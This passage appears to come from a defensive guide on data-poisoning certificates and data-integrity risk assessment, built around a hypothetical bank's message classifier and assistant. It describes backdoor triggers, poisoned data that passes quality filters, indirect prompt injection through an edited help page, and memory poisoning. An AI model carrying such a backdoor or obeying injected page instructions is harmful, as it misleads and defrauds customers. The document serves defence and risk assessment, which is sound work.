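The fall in backdoor success from 40–48% to below 6% came from a separate experiment. The trigger was the question "What do you think?", and the attack made the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. Success was the increase in mentions compared with a clean model. Against OLMo-1B, the attack worked best with Tesla, where the ensemble cut its success from 48.9% to 5.7%. Against Qwen1.5-4B, it worked best with immigration, where success fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. Against Gemma2-2B, success was only between 1% and 13% even without an ensemble.

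The attacker poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than the nine changes the certificates can cover, so the result is purely empirical.

Voting may not be the only cause of the improvement. At that level of poisoning, about 10% of every partition is poisoned after a random split, so no model was trained on clean data. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained each model in the ensemble for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. The shorter training may itself have weakened the backdoor. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps on the full dataset would help separate the two explanations.

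### Who decides what counts as harmful

A validity certificate covers only the harmful outputs on its list. For the bank's assistant, writing that list requires both the model developers, who know how the software works, and the fraud team, who know how criminals move money. An attacker will still look for harmful outputs that neither group thought of.

Free text is hard to cover because one instruction can be worded in many ways. If each word in a ten-word instruction to mix bleach and ammonia, with no warning, has three acceptable choices, the instruction has 59,049 versions. TPA also tests the harmful text as the start of the reply, so a reply that opens with "Happy to help" and then gives the same instruction follows a different sequence of votes and needs its own certificate.

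Whether an output is harmful can depend on context, which a fixed list of dangerous phrases cannot capture. "Pay Khan £500" is correct if the customer asked for the payment and theft if not. Harmful omissions are also easy to overlook. An attacker who makes the assistant ignore fraud reports does serious damage without making it produce any phrase on the list.

Listing the allowed outputs is often easier than listing the harmful ones. The bank could require the payee and the amount to match the customer's request, treat every other value as harmful, and leave the wording of the greeting uncertified. For the payee field, this amounts to requiring stability. An ordinary program could enforce the same rule by comparing the payment with the request, whatever the model writes, and would also catch mismatches that poisoning didn't cause.

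### Does certified robustness amount to security?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. They write mainly about attackers who alter a trained model's input, so each premise of their argument needs checking before anyone applies it to poisoning.

Their central premise is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, whether the current answer is right or wrong. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for everything with 75% confidence, and so gets a certificate on every input. They conclude that a certificate can't show whether an attacker has altered the input. Both points apply fully to training data. Balcan and colleagues' always-negative learner is the equivalent of the constant classifier, and the 60 planted messages produce a poisoned answer with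 a reasonably large radius.

Certificates can also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses the certified radius to guide its search for a harmful input. The attack found the smallest alteration 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the alteration by more than 10%. Those figures don't transfer to poisoning, because the attacker normally has to plant the data before the developer can compute a certificate. But if the bank retrains every month and publishes its radii, an attacker could learn that the prediction for one kind of message might flip after four changes, while another needs at least 51. The guarantees would still hold, because they already assume an attacker who knows everything, but the attacker would waste less effort.

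Cullen and colleagues also warn that the attacker may not keep to the norm used in the certificate, and a limit in one norm can be weak in another. This applies to any poisoning certificate that limits how far each example can move. Partition aggregation avoids the problem by allowing arbitrary examples, but a limit counted in one unit, such as messages, can still be weak when counted in another, such as contributors.

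A guarantee can't be relied on if the code that computes it is unsafe. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three vulnerabilities in a published certifier that checks robustness to altered inputs. Two were bugs and the third was caused by rounding. One bug let anyone who chose a model's starting parameters obtain certificates for inputs that weren't robust. Partition aggregation is less exposed to such errors than methods that compute long chains of numerical bounds, because counting votes takes only a few lines of code.

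Their final premise is a warning that the word "guaranteed" could lead organisations to neglect other defences, making certificates "security theater". This concern is not specific to altered inputs. It is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring how often such neglect happens, and stating the threat model clearly beside every radius might prevent much of it.

#### What a conditional guarantee still excludes

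The best reply is that a certificate can be useful without providing complete security. Mangal and colleagues, writing two years earlier about altered inputs, call resistance to small changes a minimal requirement for security-critical systems. They also argue that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until someone invents a better attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, but think the false confidence it creates is likely to outweigh the benefit.

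For poisoning, there is a stronger reply than the one they give. The bank estimated that one attacker could reach 38 partitions, and the prediction for the fraud report has a radius of 50 partitions. If that estimate and the other premises hold, the attacker cannot change that prediction, whatever wording, timing or trigger the planted messages use. A filter offers no such guarantee, as the attacks that evaded five outlier detectors showed.

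A certificate gives a developer reliable information when someone knows the correct answer for the input. If a member of the fraud team reads the message and confirms that "fraud report" is right, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will still give that answer after any attack within the radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that a developer can rely only on the absence of a certificate, although that is true when nobody knows the correct answer. Having staff check the answers also exposes a classifier that always gives the same one, because it will be wrong on most of the messages they check. The bank has to recompute the radius each time it retrains, since 500 new genuine messages count as 500 changes to the old dataset.

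## What a complete data-integrity risk assessment contains

A certificate can show that no attack within the budget will change the classifier's output for a fraud report. Before deploying the classifier, the bank also needs to know what else could corrupt its data, who would notice, and how it would recover. A data-integrity risk assessment answers these questions and ends with a named person accepting or rejecting the remaining risk.

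The bank can work through it in this order:

1. Define the system in scope and the outcomes it must prevent.
2. List all the data that shape the system's behaviour.
3. Record who can change each kind of data, at every stage.
4. Identify threats, including accidents.
5. Choose controls, and write down the premises on which each one depends.
6. Estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after counting the controls.
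7. Name an owner and record a decision.

### Scope and unacceptable outcomes

The scope should name a specific model version, its task and the people who rely on it. For example, "the bank's AI" is too vague if the bank has a message classifier and a payment assistant that use different data and can do different kinds of harm.

The bank should settle the outcomes before it looks at threats, because they determine which guarantees are relevant. It might list these:

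- A fraud report waits more than an hour because the classifier sent it to the wrong team.
- The classifier misroutes more than 5% of all messages in a day.
- The assistant pays someone the customer did not name.
- The assistant gives customers false advice about a scam.

Certificates for single messages help with the first outcome, and a bound on average error helps with the second. A program that compares each payment with the customer's request addresses the third more directly than any certificate. The fourth may be unrelated to training data.

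*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires organisations to document security risks as part of deciding whether to build a system, while they can still choose different data.

### All the data that shape behaviour

The inventory has to cover more than the training set in a theorem. The table lists the main kinds of data for the bank's two systems. Its entries apply if the bank partitions training messages by contributor, and the last column refers to the fraud report with a radius of 50.

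| Data | Who can change it outside the bank | Who can change it inside the bank | Covered by the certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The model's publisher and anyone whose pages it scraped | Nobody, though staff could load the wrong model file | No |
| Fine-tuning messages | Contributors and anyone with their passwords | Annotators, administrators and engineers | Up to 50 contributors, but not administrators |
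| Preference data for the assistant | The labelling contractor | Administrators and engineers | No |
| Synthetic messages | The generator's publisher | Whoever writes the generator's instructions | Yes, if they stay in one partition |
| Evaluation data | Contributors | Annotators and the test team | No |
| Retrieval documents | Authors of outside pages | Staff who edit help pages | No |
| The assistant's memory | Customers and anyone using their accounts | Engineers who maintain the memory software | No |

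ETSI also requires the inventory to record how these assets depend on one another, and recommends logging changes to the assistant's standing instructions.

A full map also divides access by stage. For the fine-tuning messages, the bank might find 400 contributors at collection, ten annotators at labelling, four engineers who can change the cleaning script, and six administrators at storage. An automated account then loads the data for training. The six administrators deserve more attention than the 400 contributors, because any one of them can alter every message. The automated account deserves as much attention as the administrators if several people know its password.

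#### Retrieval and memory

A language model can also take in new data when it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones along with the user's question. NIST explains that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker who edits a document can use it to give the model instructions. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.

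Suppose someone edits one of the bank's help pages to say that customers must pay a delivery fee before they can report a scam. The assistant could repeat this to the next customer who asks. The attacker needs one page, not 250, and doesn't have to wait for the bank to retrain. A certificate for the assistant's training data would still be true, because a model trained on clean data would read the same false page.

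An assistant's memory can prolong the effects of a brief attack. If someone controls a customer's account for an hour and tells the bank's assistant that Khan is a trusted payee, the assistant may still remember that claim after the customer recovers the account. If the bank later fine-tunes the assistant on stored conversations, the claim also becomes training data.

The bank could reuse the voting idea for retrieved pages. Suppose the assistant answers a yes-or-no question nine times, using a different page each time, and "no" wins by 7 to 2. Changing two of the nine pages can at worst make the vote 5 to 4, so the answer is still "no". This protection fails if the attacker can fill the search results with new pages, since five planted pages would be a majority.

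NIST suggests that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed and that they limit the harm it can do, for example by using several models with different permissions. The bank could have one model read outside pages and another, which never sees those pages, prepare payments.

### Threats, including accidents

For each entry in the map, the bank considers what someone could gain by changing the data and what could go wrong by accident. Accidents need their own entries. If an export script starts sending amounts in pence instead of pounds, every amount becomes a hundred times larger and no radius is big enough to cover the change, but a simple check on the range of values would catch it.

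*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with CISA, the FBI and agencies in three other countries, gives a similar example, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. It also lists missing metadata and near-duplicate records as risks.

Feedback loops can arise by accident or through an attack. Suppose the bank retrains on last month's messages and labels each one with the team that closed the case. If the classifier sends a fraud report to the card team and an employee closes it there, the next model trains on the wrong label. An attacker only has to start this process. NIST describes a comparable attack on industrial control systems, whose attack detectors often retrain on data collected during operation. An attacker who imitates faulty sensor signals while the detector is learning can make it ignore a real attack later.

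Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses these loops by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs.

### The register of premises

Each control works only under certain conditions, and the bank should record these in a register. Each entry should state the condition exactly and give the evidence for it, the date of that evidence, an owner, what would refute the condition, and the consequence if it is false. "Contributor accounts are secure" would be a poor entry because it is too vague to refute. Two invented entries from the bank's register follow, one strong and one weak.

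| Field | Strong entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | Changing one contributor's messages in any way alters the training file of one partition only. | One attacker can control at most 12 contributors' accounts. |
| Evidence | An engineer from another team reviewed the code. A test replaced each of the 400 contributors' messages in turn and compared the digests of all 200 files. One digest changed each time. | The largest known incident involved four accounts. The security team tripled that figure to allow for incidents it had missed. |
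| Date | 14 September 2026, for the current version of the code | 2 March 2026 |
| Owner | Head of data engineering | Head of account security |
| What would refute it | A test in which two digests change, or a cleaning step that compares messages from different contributors | A phishing exercise in which more than 12 contributors give away their passwords |
| Consequence if false | One contributor could change several votes, so the bank suspends every certificate until it fixes the code. | The fraud report's certificate still holds for up to 24 accounts, but not for 25. |

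The first entry is strong because the test covered every contributor and anyone with access can repeat it. But the test tried only some of the messages a contributor could write, so the code review has to cover the rest. The second entry is weak because the next incident could be larger than the largest known one, and the factor of three is a guess.

The last row shows how much an error in the estimate of 12 contributors would matter. The bank earlier estimated that an attacker could also reach 25 partitions through forum pages and one through generated messages. With 24 contributors, the total is 50 partitions, which the fraud report's radius just covers. The true number of contributors could therefore be twice the estimate without affecting this certificate.

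Suppose the bank then runs a phishing exercise and 5% of its 400 contributors, or 20 people, give away their passwords. This refutes the statement and brings the attacker's total to 46 partitions. The guarantee still holds for the fraud report, but no longer for messages with a radius between 38 and 45. The bank should correct the entry and count those messages.

### Why a certificate does not replace other controls

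Other controls supply evidence for the certificate's assumptions and deal with the attacks it does not cover. They also help the bank notice when something has gone wrong, which a certificate cannot do.

#### Records, signatures and access

NSA recommends a signed database of where data came from, with a ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones. The original data carries a digital signature, and anyone who later changes it signs the new version. Even a cropped image goes in as a new entry. The software checks the signature when a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the organisation aborts training and audits the whole database.

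The ledger gives the bank direct evidence of changes made in storage. The bank can count how many records changed since collection and see who changed them, instead of assuming that nobody did. But the ledger would not show that a message was already poisoned when it arrived through a contributor's account. Signatures help the bank trace a harmful change by an administrator, and access control reduces the number of people who could make one.

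For data from public sources, ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher later reports that a site served poisoned files for two weeks in May, a developer with these records can check whether they downloaded anything from the site during those weeks.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, proposes further measures for companies that build the most capable models:

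- Track all the data that go into training in a way that nobody can tamper with.
- Prevent anyone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has different parameters or a different prompt.
- Treat data generated partway through training with extra caution, and add it only after tracking and checking its origin.

The first measure closes a gap left by signed snapshots, which do not prove that the training run used only the approved data. The second prevents an attack that involves no poisoning. *ML research directions* proposes these measures but does not test how well they work.

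#### Filtering

Filters can remove poison that a certificate would otherwise have to tolerate, but they are unreliable against attackers who know how the filters work. According to NIST, data cleaning works better against attackers who control a large share of the data than against stealthy attacks. Koh and colleagues showed the same weakness in outlier detectors by evading them.

Many developers also filter for quality, keeping only text that a scoring program rates as well written or useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested whether this filtering removes poisoned fine-tuning data. They found that it removes many openly harmful examples, which tend to get low scores, but that examples that look harmless and weaken a model's safety training scored about as well as ordinary data. When they fine-tuned a model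 on 100 of the highest-scoring examples, it gave more harmful responses.

Poisoned examples can also be designed to score well on quality filters. In one set of experiments, more than 90% of such examples based on harmful text survived a filter that discarded 90% of the data. Models trained on the surviving examples had average harmfulness scores between 3.30 and 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 5. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and another language model rated the responses, so the exact scores may not apply to commercial systems. But poisoned examples can probably pass quality filters in those systems too, because a quality score measures how good the text is, not how training on it will change a model.

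Filtering can raise the poisoned share, as Li and colleagues observed with one method. Suppose a filter keeps 100 of 990 harmless examples and 5 of 10 harmful ones. The number of harmful examples halves, but their share rises from 1% to almost 5%. The lower count matters most for a backdoor, while the higher share could make general degradation worse.

The type of filter also affects the certificate. If the bank keeps every message that scores above a fixed threshold, an inserted message still changes at most one partition. If it keeps the 20,000 highest-scoring messages, an inserted message can also push an honest one out of a different partition. Each insertion can then change two partitions, so a radius of 50 partitions covers only 25 insertions.

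The NSA recommends two further approaches that need care. One is to trust web data only if it appears on many sites, which stops helping once other sites copy the poisoned page. The other is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that doubling the clean data made little difference to a backdoor, so this may work only against attacks on general performance.

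#### Trial poisoning and audits of the model

In a poisoning exercise, the bank's staff plant marked records in an isolated copy of the pipeline. They check how many reach the training file, whether the classifier's behaviour changes, and how long unwarned colleagues take to find the records.

Even if the filter catches all 60 planted messages, it may still miss others. A filter that misses one poisoned message in 20 would catch all 60 about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to the kinds of poison the staff tried. NIST recommends that people who propose a defence also try to break it, and warns that defences often look powerful until someone tries a new type of attack.

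Forethought suggests restricting details of the filtering method if an attacker could otherwise practise against it, though a certificate doesn't depend on such secrecy. Staff turnover and break-ins can expose a filter's design, so the bank should also run the exercise with attackers who know the design.

Audits of the trained model check for bad behaviour whatever its cause, so they can find problems that entered through the pretrained model or the training code. Auditors can test the model's answers and inspect its internal workings. According to NIST, most methods for finding backdoors target image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. One method that learns to recognise backdoored models requires training thousands of models for comparison.

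Auditors need to test the exact file that the bank will deploy. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and NIST cites research in which compression made a model that had seemed harmless harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no audit can prove that a model has no backdoor.

#### Monitoring

Monitoring overall accuracy can reveal general degradation but easily misses a backdoor. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 messages a day with 95% accuracy, and a backdoor misroutes 20 of them. Accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, about the size of its normal daily variation. The bank would do better to monitor fraud reports separately and record every message that staff have to redirect to another team.

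Performance also declines without an attack when customers start writing about new things, which is called data drift. NSA suggests that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but it doesn't reliably rule out either cause. The switch from pounds to pence would be abrupt even though it isn't an attack, and an attacker who plants one message a month would cause slow changes.

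An ensemble can provide an earlier warning. If three models in the 200-model ensemble switch from "fraud report" to "card problem" after retraining, the overall answer doesn't change. But the partitions those three models were trained on contain only six contributors, so the bank can check their recent messages quickly. Some models will switch just because the new data differ, so most of these checks will find nothing.

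#### Tracing, rollback and retraining

ETSI notes that developers often discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a wrong answer from the deployed system back to the training examples responsible. This method needs the original data and reliable records of where each example came from, so a developer who deletes training data to save space may be unable to investigate.

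ETSI requires organisations to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans, and recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state". It can be hard to know which state was good. If an attacker planted messages in March and the bank finds them in September, every backup since then contains them. Restoring February's data would remove the planted messages, but it would also remove six months of legitimate ones.

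If the bank can identify the poisoned messages, it can remove them and retrain only the models whose partitions contained them. For sixty messages from one contributor, the bank would retrain about 52 models if it partitions by content hash, but only one if it partitions by contributor.

Suppose staff notice that fraud reports containing "as agreed with Priya" keep reaching the card team. The bank's response could go as follows:

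1. Send every message containing the phrase to a member of staff.
2. Copy the data, models and logs before anyone starts cleaning up.
3. Trace the poisoned messages and everything made from them, including synthetic messages and later models.
4. Remove them and retrain, or restore a version that predates them.
5. Test the new model on messages with and without the phrase, then recompute the certificates.
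6. Search old messages for the phrase and contact customers whose reports went astray.

The bank may have to clean the retrieval documents and the assistant's memory separately, because retraining changes neither of them.

### Residual risk, an owner and a decision

For each unacceptable outcome, the assessment records the risk that remains if the chosen controls work as the evidence suggests, and how that risk changes if a weak premise is false. ETSI warns organisations to expect higher risk in AI systems even after they apply controls.

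The owner should be someone who is accountable for any harm and has the authority to switch the system off. The engineer who built the classifier is a poor choice, because they would complete their own project by approving it. For the bank, the head of fraud operations would be better.

The decision needs conditions and an end date. For example, the head of fraud operations might approve the classifier for six months, provided that staff read every message with a radius below ten and the security team retests the account premise by December. Approval lapses if the team misses that date.

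NIST deliberately does not specify how organisations should make this decision given the available attacks and defences, so the bank has to set its own limit. It should do so before it sees the estimate, or it may be tempted to choose a limit that the system already meets.

### What official documents require

The official documents differ in legal force. NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences and imposes no duties. The joint guidance is also voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the guidance. ETSI's document is a European standard that separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

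Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act are legally binding only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. As originally adopted, Article 10 requires data-management practices that cover how the developer collected the training, validation and testing data and where they came from, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes the further requirement that the data be relevant and sufficiently representative.

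These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products. A classifier that only sorts customer messages is probably not high-risk, but the bank should get legal advice before relying on that.

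| Document | Main requirements or advice on data integrity | Treatment of certified bounds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Describes data cleaning, origin records, hash checks, robust training and forensics | Lists them as one defence among several and calls for more research |
| NSA | Signed ledger, hash checks, and fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters | No credit; recommends ensembles, and formal verification where possible |
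| ETSI | Inventory, threat model, records of public data, recovery plan, and new tests after major updates | No credit in its requirements for design, development or testing |
| Article 10 | Suitable data management, including the origin of data | No specific credit |
| Article 15 | Where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoning | No specific credit |

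None of these documents allows a developer to drop another control on the basis of a certified bound. NIST comes closest to recognising the value of such bounds. It names partition aggregation among the certified defences and calls the results encouraging, but wants research to extend them to more complex models, more types of data and weaker assumptions about the data distribution.

NSA recommends ensembles because malicious inputs may affect only some of the models, which is similar to Levine and Feizi's argument. But the guidance does not require the models to be trained on separate data. An ensemble of 200 models trained on the same messages would satisfy the guidance but have no certified radius, because one poisoned message could affect all of them.

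A certificate could still be useful evidence under Article 15 that the developer took a measure to prevent poisoning from changing particular answers. It contributes little to detecting, responding to or resolving an attack, so the developer would need other controls for those tasks.

### What frontier developers disclose

If the bank fine-tunes a model from a frontier developer, its assessment depends on how well that developer protected the training data. The bank could look for evidence in the developer's risk report, or in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

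In 2025, NIST observed that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details about their data sources. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies audited their trained models but did not reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another. Forethought was judging from outside, and a company may have good controls that it keeps confidential.

NSA advises customers to ask for a formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. The word "known" makes the certification weak evidence, because a developer that never looked for poison could honestly sign it. NSA also asks developers for evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which would be more useful to the bank.

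A risk report that supported the bank's premise would identify which training stages have complete data records and who could have added data outside those records. It would also describe how the developer checks that the deployed model is the one it audited, and how many deliberately planted backdoors the auditors found. Without these details, the bank should record the premise as weak and limit the harm the model could do if the premise is false.

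### When to reassess

Recomputing radii after each monthly retraining is routine, and software can do it. The bank should reopen the assessment itself when something changes a premise, a threat or a possible outcome:

- A new data source, supplier or kind of user feedback enters training. The bank updates the inventory and the map of access.
- Someone changes the cleaning, filtering or partitioning code. The bank repeats the test that alters one contributor's messages at a time.
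- The bank adopts a new pretrained model, compresses its current one or makes another major update. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model with a new security evaluation.
- The assistant gains a new tool, retrieval source or permission. A wrong answer that was once merely embarrassing might now move money.
- A security incident occurs at the bank or a supplier, even if nobody finds altered data.
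- Researchers publish an attack that needs fewer poisoned examples or evades a filter the bank uses.
- An observation refutes a premise in the register, or the evidence for it passes its expiry date.
- Staff start using the classifier's answers for a decision outside the original scope.
- The owner leaves or loses the authority to switch the system off.

Some of these events happen outside the bank, so it will learn of them only if someone is assigned to watch for them. Contracts can require suppliers to report incidents and changes to their models. For public datasets, the bank can repeat its hash checks on a schedule and investigate any file that no longer matches.

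## Estimating the risk that remains: a worked assessment

While all of a certificate's premises hold, poisoning cannot change the certified answer. It can do so only if at least one premise fails, so adding up the premises' chances of failing gives an upper bound:

chance that poisoning changes a certified answer ≤ chance that premise 1 fails + … + chance that premise n fails

To see why, imagine 1,000 possible versions of next year. One premise fails in 20 of them and another fails in 10. At least one premise fails in 30 versions if the two never fail together, but in only 20 if the second fails only when the first does. The total can't exceed 30, so the bound holds whether or not the failures are independent.

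*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls this calculation the "sum of doubts". It is exact only when no two failures can happen together. Independent failures sometimes coincide, so the true figure is slightly lower than the sum. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) derives the calculation step by step but wrongly describes it as exact when the failures are independent.

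The bound is only useful if every premise is reliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the example of four components that each work 75% of the time. Their chances of failing add up to 100%, so the bound allows for at least one of them failing every time. Tightening the bound requires information about how the failures are related. Barrett and colleagues calculate that an argument with seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

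The bound also says nothing about inputs that have no certificate, because poisoning could change those answers even if every premise held.

### The bank's figures

Suppose the bank partitions its messages by contributor, trains on no other data, and has certified its answer to the fraud report against 50 compromised contributors. The probabilities below are invented.

| Event within a year | Without the certificate | With the certificate |
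|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over at least one contributor's account | 10% | Not counted |
| An attacker takes over more than 50 accounts | Included above | 0.5% |
| Someone alters the pretrained model | 1% | 1% |
| Someone alters the shared labelling pipeline | 2% | 2% |
| Someone alters the training code | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Upper bound | 13.5% | 4% |

The certificate lowers the bound by 9.5 percentage points. Of the remaining 4 points, 3.5 come from the pretrained model, the labelling pipeline and the training code, which the certificate does not cover. A larger radius could remove at most 0.5 points, and it might make the classifier less accurate. Securing the labelling pipeline could remove 2 points.

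*Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier statement of the method that Bloomfield and Rushby use, recommends about the same high level of confidence in every claim. By that standard, the bank should work on the labelling pipeline next.

Without a certificate, the bank has to count even one account takeover as a possible success for the attacker. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) supports this caution by proving that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor in some models. But many takeovers would leave the classifier unchanged, since most people who steal a bank customer's password want money. If one takeover in five changed the classifier's answer, the actual risk from this route would be 2%, and the certificate would reduce it by between 1.5 and 2 points. The 9.5-point fall is in the risk that the bank cannot rule out, and the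 actual risk may fall by much less.

#### Premises missing from the list

The calculation assumes that the list of premises is complete. The table leaves out the bank's six administrators, who can edit the stored data. If the chance that one of them does so is 1% a year, the bound rises from 4% to 5%. Small omissions also add up, and 20 forgotten premises, each with a 0.1% chance of failing, would add another two percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that ten minor concerns might be acceptable but 100 might not.

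They also give a formula that allows for mistakes in the assessment itself:

overall risk = chance the assessment is right × risk if it is right + chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong

If the bank is 90% sure of its assessment and thinks the risk would be 30% if the assessment were wrong, the overall risk is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%. Nearly half of that comes from the second term, which rests on two guesses about what the bank may have overlooked.

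### Which judgement drives the decision

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see whether the decision changes. Suppose the head of fraud operations set a limit of 5% before seeing the estimate. The bank asks its specialists for a plausible range for each probability and recalculates the bound for the fraud report:

| Event | Estimate | Plausible range | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
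| More than 50 accounts taken over | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1% | 3.6% to 4.5% |
| Pretrained model altered | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 3.2% to 8% |
| Labelling pipeline altered | 2% | 0.5% to 6% | 2.5% to 8% |
| Training code altered | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1% | 3.6% to 4.5% |

Only the pretrained model and the labelling pipeline can individually push the bound over the 5% limit. This happens if the figure for the pretrained model is above 2% or the figure for labelling is above 3%. The bank should look for better evidence about these two, and would gain little from arguing over whether the figure for the training code is 0.5% or 1%.

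The 10% chance that an attacker takes over at least one account affects how far the certificate lowers the bound, but not the 4% bound for a certified answer. The certificate would lower the bound from 5.5% to 4% if that chance were 2%, and from 33.5% to 4% if it were 30%.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a more detailed measure of confidence that separates disbelief from uncertainty. The distinction would help the bank, because its 2% for labelling might reflect a known weakness that it can fix, while its 1% for the pretrained model might mostly reflect how little the publisher has disclosed.

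### Uncertified messages and the cost of errors

Suppose 80% of fraud reports have a radius of at least 50. For simplicity, the bank treats the other 20% as having no certificate, so their bound is 13.5%. The average bound for fraud reports is then:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 13.5% = 5.9%

The average is above the 5% limit, although the bound for each certified report is below it. Combining such averages with the cost of an error gives the largest expected loss from poisoning:

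| Kind of message | Share certified | Average bound | Cost of one error | Largest expected loss per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud report | 80% | 5.9% | £5,000 | £295,000 |
| Card problem | 60% | 7.8% | £20 | £1,560 |
| General question | 90% | 4.95% | £1 | £50 |

Card problems have the highest average bound, but almost all of the possible loss comes from fraud reports. For every 1,000 of them, the bank could reduce the largest expected loss in several ways:

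- Having staff read the 200 uncertified reports would remove up to £135,000.
- Securing the labelling pipeline would remove up to £100,000.
- Raising the radius of the 200 uncertified reports to 50 would remove up to £95,000.
- Raising the radius of the 800 certified reports would remove up to £20,000.

These savings overlap, so the bank can't add them together. For example, if staff already read the uncertified reports, securing the labelling pipeline would save only another £80,000.

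Poisoning may not be the largest source of loss. If the classifier misroutes 3% of fraud reports without any attack, the bank's expected loss is £150,000 per 1,000 reports, and no certificate reduces that loss.

The averages also don't show how the losses would occur, so the owner needs to see the figures below as well as the expected loss. In most years poisoning would cost nothing, but a successful attack could send all 1,000 reports to the wrong team and cost £5 million. The chance that poisoning changes at least one fraud report in a year could still be as high as 13.5%, because an attacker with a single account can target the uncertified reports.

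### Probabilities without a record

A yearly probability of 0.5% means about one event in 200 years, which is far longer than any bank has kept records on its training code. Ten years without an incident would be weak evidence for a probability that low, because even if the true probability were 26% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in ten years. The bank may also have missed an incident.

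Figures like these are therefore judgements, and people can misuse them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. They also describe a failure caused by avoiding numbers, in which officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

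The bank can make its judgements easier to check by using the Delphi method, in which several specialists estimate each probability separately, explain their reasoning to one another and then revise their figures. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of the specialists, so that others can repeat the process. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

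The bank should also be careful about using its detector to justify a lower probability. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) identifies conditions under which two families of detection methods cannot find a backdoor.

### Attackers who change route

Attackers, unlike accidents, respond to new controls. If the bank secures its labelling pipeline, someone who would have attacked it may try the pretrained model or the training code instead. Because of this adaptive displacement, the bank can't delete the 2% for labelling and leave the other figures unchanged. If half of those attacks moved to another route and succeeded, the bound would fall from 4% to 3%, not to 2%.

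The certificate can cause displacement too. An attacker who learns that taking over 50 accounts would not be enough may decide to bribe an annotator. Most people who steal passwords have no interest in the classifier, so only a small part of the 9.5 points that the certificate removed would move. But if one point moved to the labelling pipeline, the bound would reach the 5% limit.

The bank therefore has to re-estimate all the probabilities each time it adds a control. The sum is still a valid upper bound if the new estimates are right. The bank should prefer controls that protect several routes at once, such as having staff read high-cost messages, because an attacker can't avoid them by changing route.

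### One cause, several failures

One event can break several premises at once. For example, an engineer might have access to the labelling pipeline, the training code and the stored data. The sum is still an upper bound under this kind of common-cause failure, because overlap only makes the true chance lower. But each premise's figure must include the risk from that engineer. If the head of labelling and the security team each assume the other has counted insiders, the total will be too low.

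The 0.5% estimate for more than 50 compromised accounts is almost entirely a judgement about common causes, such as a breach of the contributors' shared login service. If thefts of the 400 contributors' passwords were independent, and the chance of at least one theft in a year were 10%, the chance of 51 thefts would be practically zero.

Common causes are more dangerous when the bank multiplies probabilities. Suppose a code review misses 10% of tampering and a repeat of the training run misses 5%. If the two checks fail independently, only 0.5% of tampering gets past both. If every change that gets past the repeat run also gets past the review, 5% gets past both, which is ten times as much. One engineer who controls both checks could defeat them every time. Bloomfield and Rushby allow multiplication for independent lines of evidence, but they also multiply the result by the confidence that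 the evidence is independent. In their example, two methods together give 99.5% confidence, which falls to 89.5% with only 90% confidence in their independence.

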